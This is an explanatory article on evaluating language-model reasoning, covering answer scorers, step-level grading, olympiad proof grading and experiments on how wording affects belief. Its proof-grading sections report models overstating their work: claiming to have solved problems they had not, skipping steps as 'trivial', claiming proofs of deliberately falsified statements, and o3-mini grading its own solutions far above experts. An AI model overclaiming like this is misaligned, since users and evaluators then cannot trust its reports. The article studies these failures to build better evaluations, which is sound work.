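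Before any prompt experiment, researchers can check the scorer by taking answers they know to be correct, lengthening them without adding claims, and seeing whether the score changes. They can also include control questions, as *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) does. It found that longer reasoning lowered accuracy on one class of questions, although the effect was clear only for the three Qwen models it tested. Accuracy did not fall on 14 control questions with definite answers, which were tested under the same five length conditions. If the scorer had penalized all long answers, accuracy would have fallen on those questions too.

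### Checking each step

A stepwise reply can reach the right answer through wrong steps. For the earlier cafeteria problem, a model might write "23 − 20 = 4" and then "4 + 6 = 9". Its answer of 9 apples is correct, but both steps are wrong. Scoring only the final answer would give this reply full marks, though a reader who learned the method from it would learn something false.

Step-level checking grades each step of a solution separately. PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023, contains about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in model-written solutions to math problems. ProcessBench, from 2024, tests how well a model can identify the earliest wrong step in such a solution, or recognize that there isn't one. Looking for the earliest error avoids disputes about whether later steps are wrong if they follow correctly from an earlier mistake.

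A checker that never reports an error would be right about every sound solution but miss every flawed one. ProcessBench therefore measures accuracy on the two groups separately and combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero if either score is zero.

For the stepwise prompt, researchers can report both the share of replies with a correct answer and the share with no wrong step. The second share measures how often a reader can rely on the written steps, but not whether the model used them to reach its answer.

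### Right answers and sound proofs

Some problems require a proof, so graders have to assess the argument itself. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 reasoning models four attempts at each of the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for high-school students. Two experts independently graded each solution from 0 to 7 against a marking scheme and noted the first step that was wrong or inadequately explained.

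The best model on the USAMO, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42 (30%), and seven of the 11 models scored below 5%. Leading models were already matching top human contestants in competitions that check only a final number. The USAMO is harder than those competitions, so the need for proof doesn't explain the whole gap.

But the experts found faults that a check of the final answer could miss. Models often noticed a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held, which can produce the right number without proving anything. Others skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. Sound reasoning could also end in a wrong answer, as when QwQ-32B worked out that every even number met the conditions of one problem, then gave its final answer as just 2. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, so their claims didn't help identify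 the failures.

Scores have since risen sharply. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the MathArena project, reports 98.2% for GPT-5.5 on the 2026 USAMO. The paper also gives results on problems with a final answer and on BrokenArXiv, a test in which researchers alter a statement from a recent math paper to make it false and ask the model to prove it. A model passes if it responds that the statement is false or that it can't prove the statement.

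| Model | Final-answer problems | USAMO 2026 proofs | False statements it did not claim to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were 4 points apart on final answers but 48 points apart on proofs. The columns cover different problems, and the USAMO has only six, so the exact gaps mean little. GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect proofs of true statements but, as the last column shows, claimed to prove most of the false ones. An ordinary proof contest can't reveal this failure because it has no false statements to prove. An experiment on a prompt such as "prove this step by step" should therefore include some false statements.

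Automatic grading of proofs has also improved. In 2025, o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while experts gave them 0.9. In 2026, GPT-5.4's grades were within a point of the final human scores for the three models that *Beyond Benchmarks* compares. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview still gave Claude Opus 4.6 66.1%, while people gave it 47.0%. The human reviewers worked after the automatic graders, which may have brought their scores closer together than independent grading would have.

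Proof graders can also work without knowing who wrote a solution. Petrov and colleagues removed the names and reasoning traces from most solutions and put them in the same format, but they tested five models too late to fully hide which solutions came from them. For another 2025 contest, the Miklós Schweitzer competition, MathArena submitted a model's solutions to the official jury, which did not know that a model had written them.

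### Testing persuasion separately

None of these methods shows whether readers believe an answer. To measure the effect of wording on belief, researchers have to keep the claim the same and change only how they express it. Each question needs four texts:

| | Plain wording | Technical wording |
|---|---|---|
| **True claim** | "This drug lowers the risk of a heart attack." | "This drug lowers the risk of myocardial infarction." |
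| **False claim** | "This drug raises the risk of a heart attack." | "This drug raises the risk of myocardial infarction." |

Each reader sees only one of the four texts, chosen at random, and decides whether to accept it. For longer explanations, the researchers can split both versions into single claims and check that the two lists match. They should also keep the length, sources and level of certainty the same, since any of these could change how convincing the text is.

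A study has to report acceptance of true claims and acceptance of false claims separately. Suppose plain wording raises acceptance of true claims from 70% to 80% and lowers acceptance of false ones from 45% to 35%. Readers have become much better at telling the two apart, but with equal numbers of true and false claims, overall acceptance stays at 57.5%, so the total alone would show no effect.

The test also needs many different claims. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), a study of whether models preserve a claim's degree of certainty when they compress their notes, began with ten claims about office work. One method improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's results by 3.7 points, which could have been due to chance. With sixty claims, the improvement was 15.3 points. In the smaller set, three wordings could move the average in either direction. A persuasion test has the same problem, because a thousand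 readers who judge ten claims provide good evidence about those ten but little about others.

Asking a model for plain language changes the content of its answer as well as the wording. To measure the combined effect, researchers can show readers the replies from the four-prompt experiment, which have already been checked for correctness. Comparing the results with those from the test that changes only the wording would show whether readers accept more wrong answers because the words are easier or because simplifying removed something that would have made them doubt the answer.
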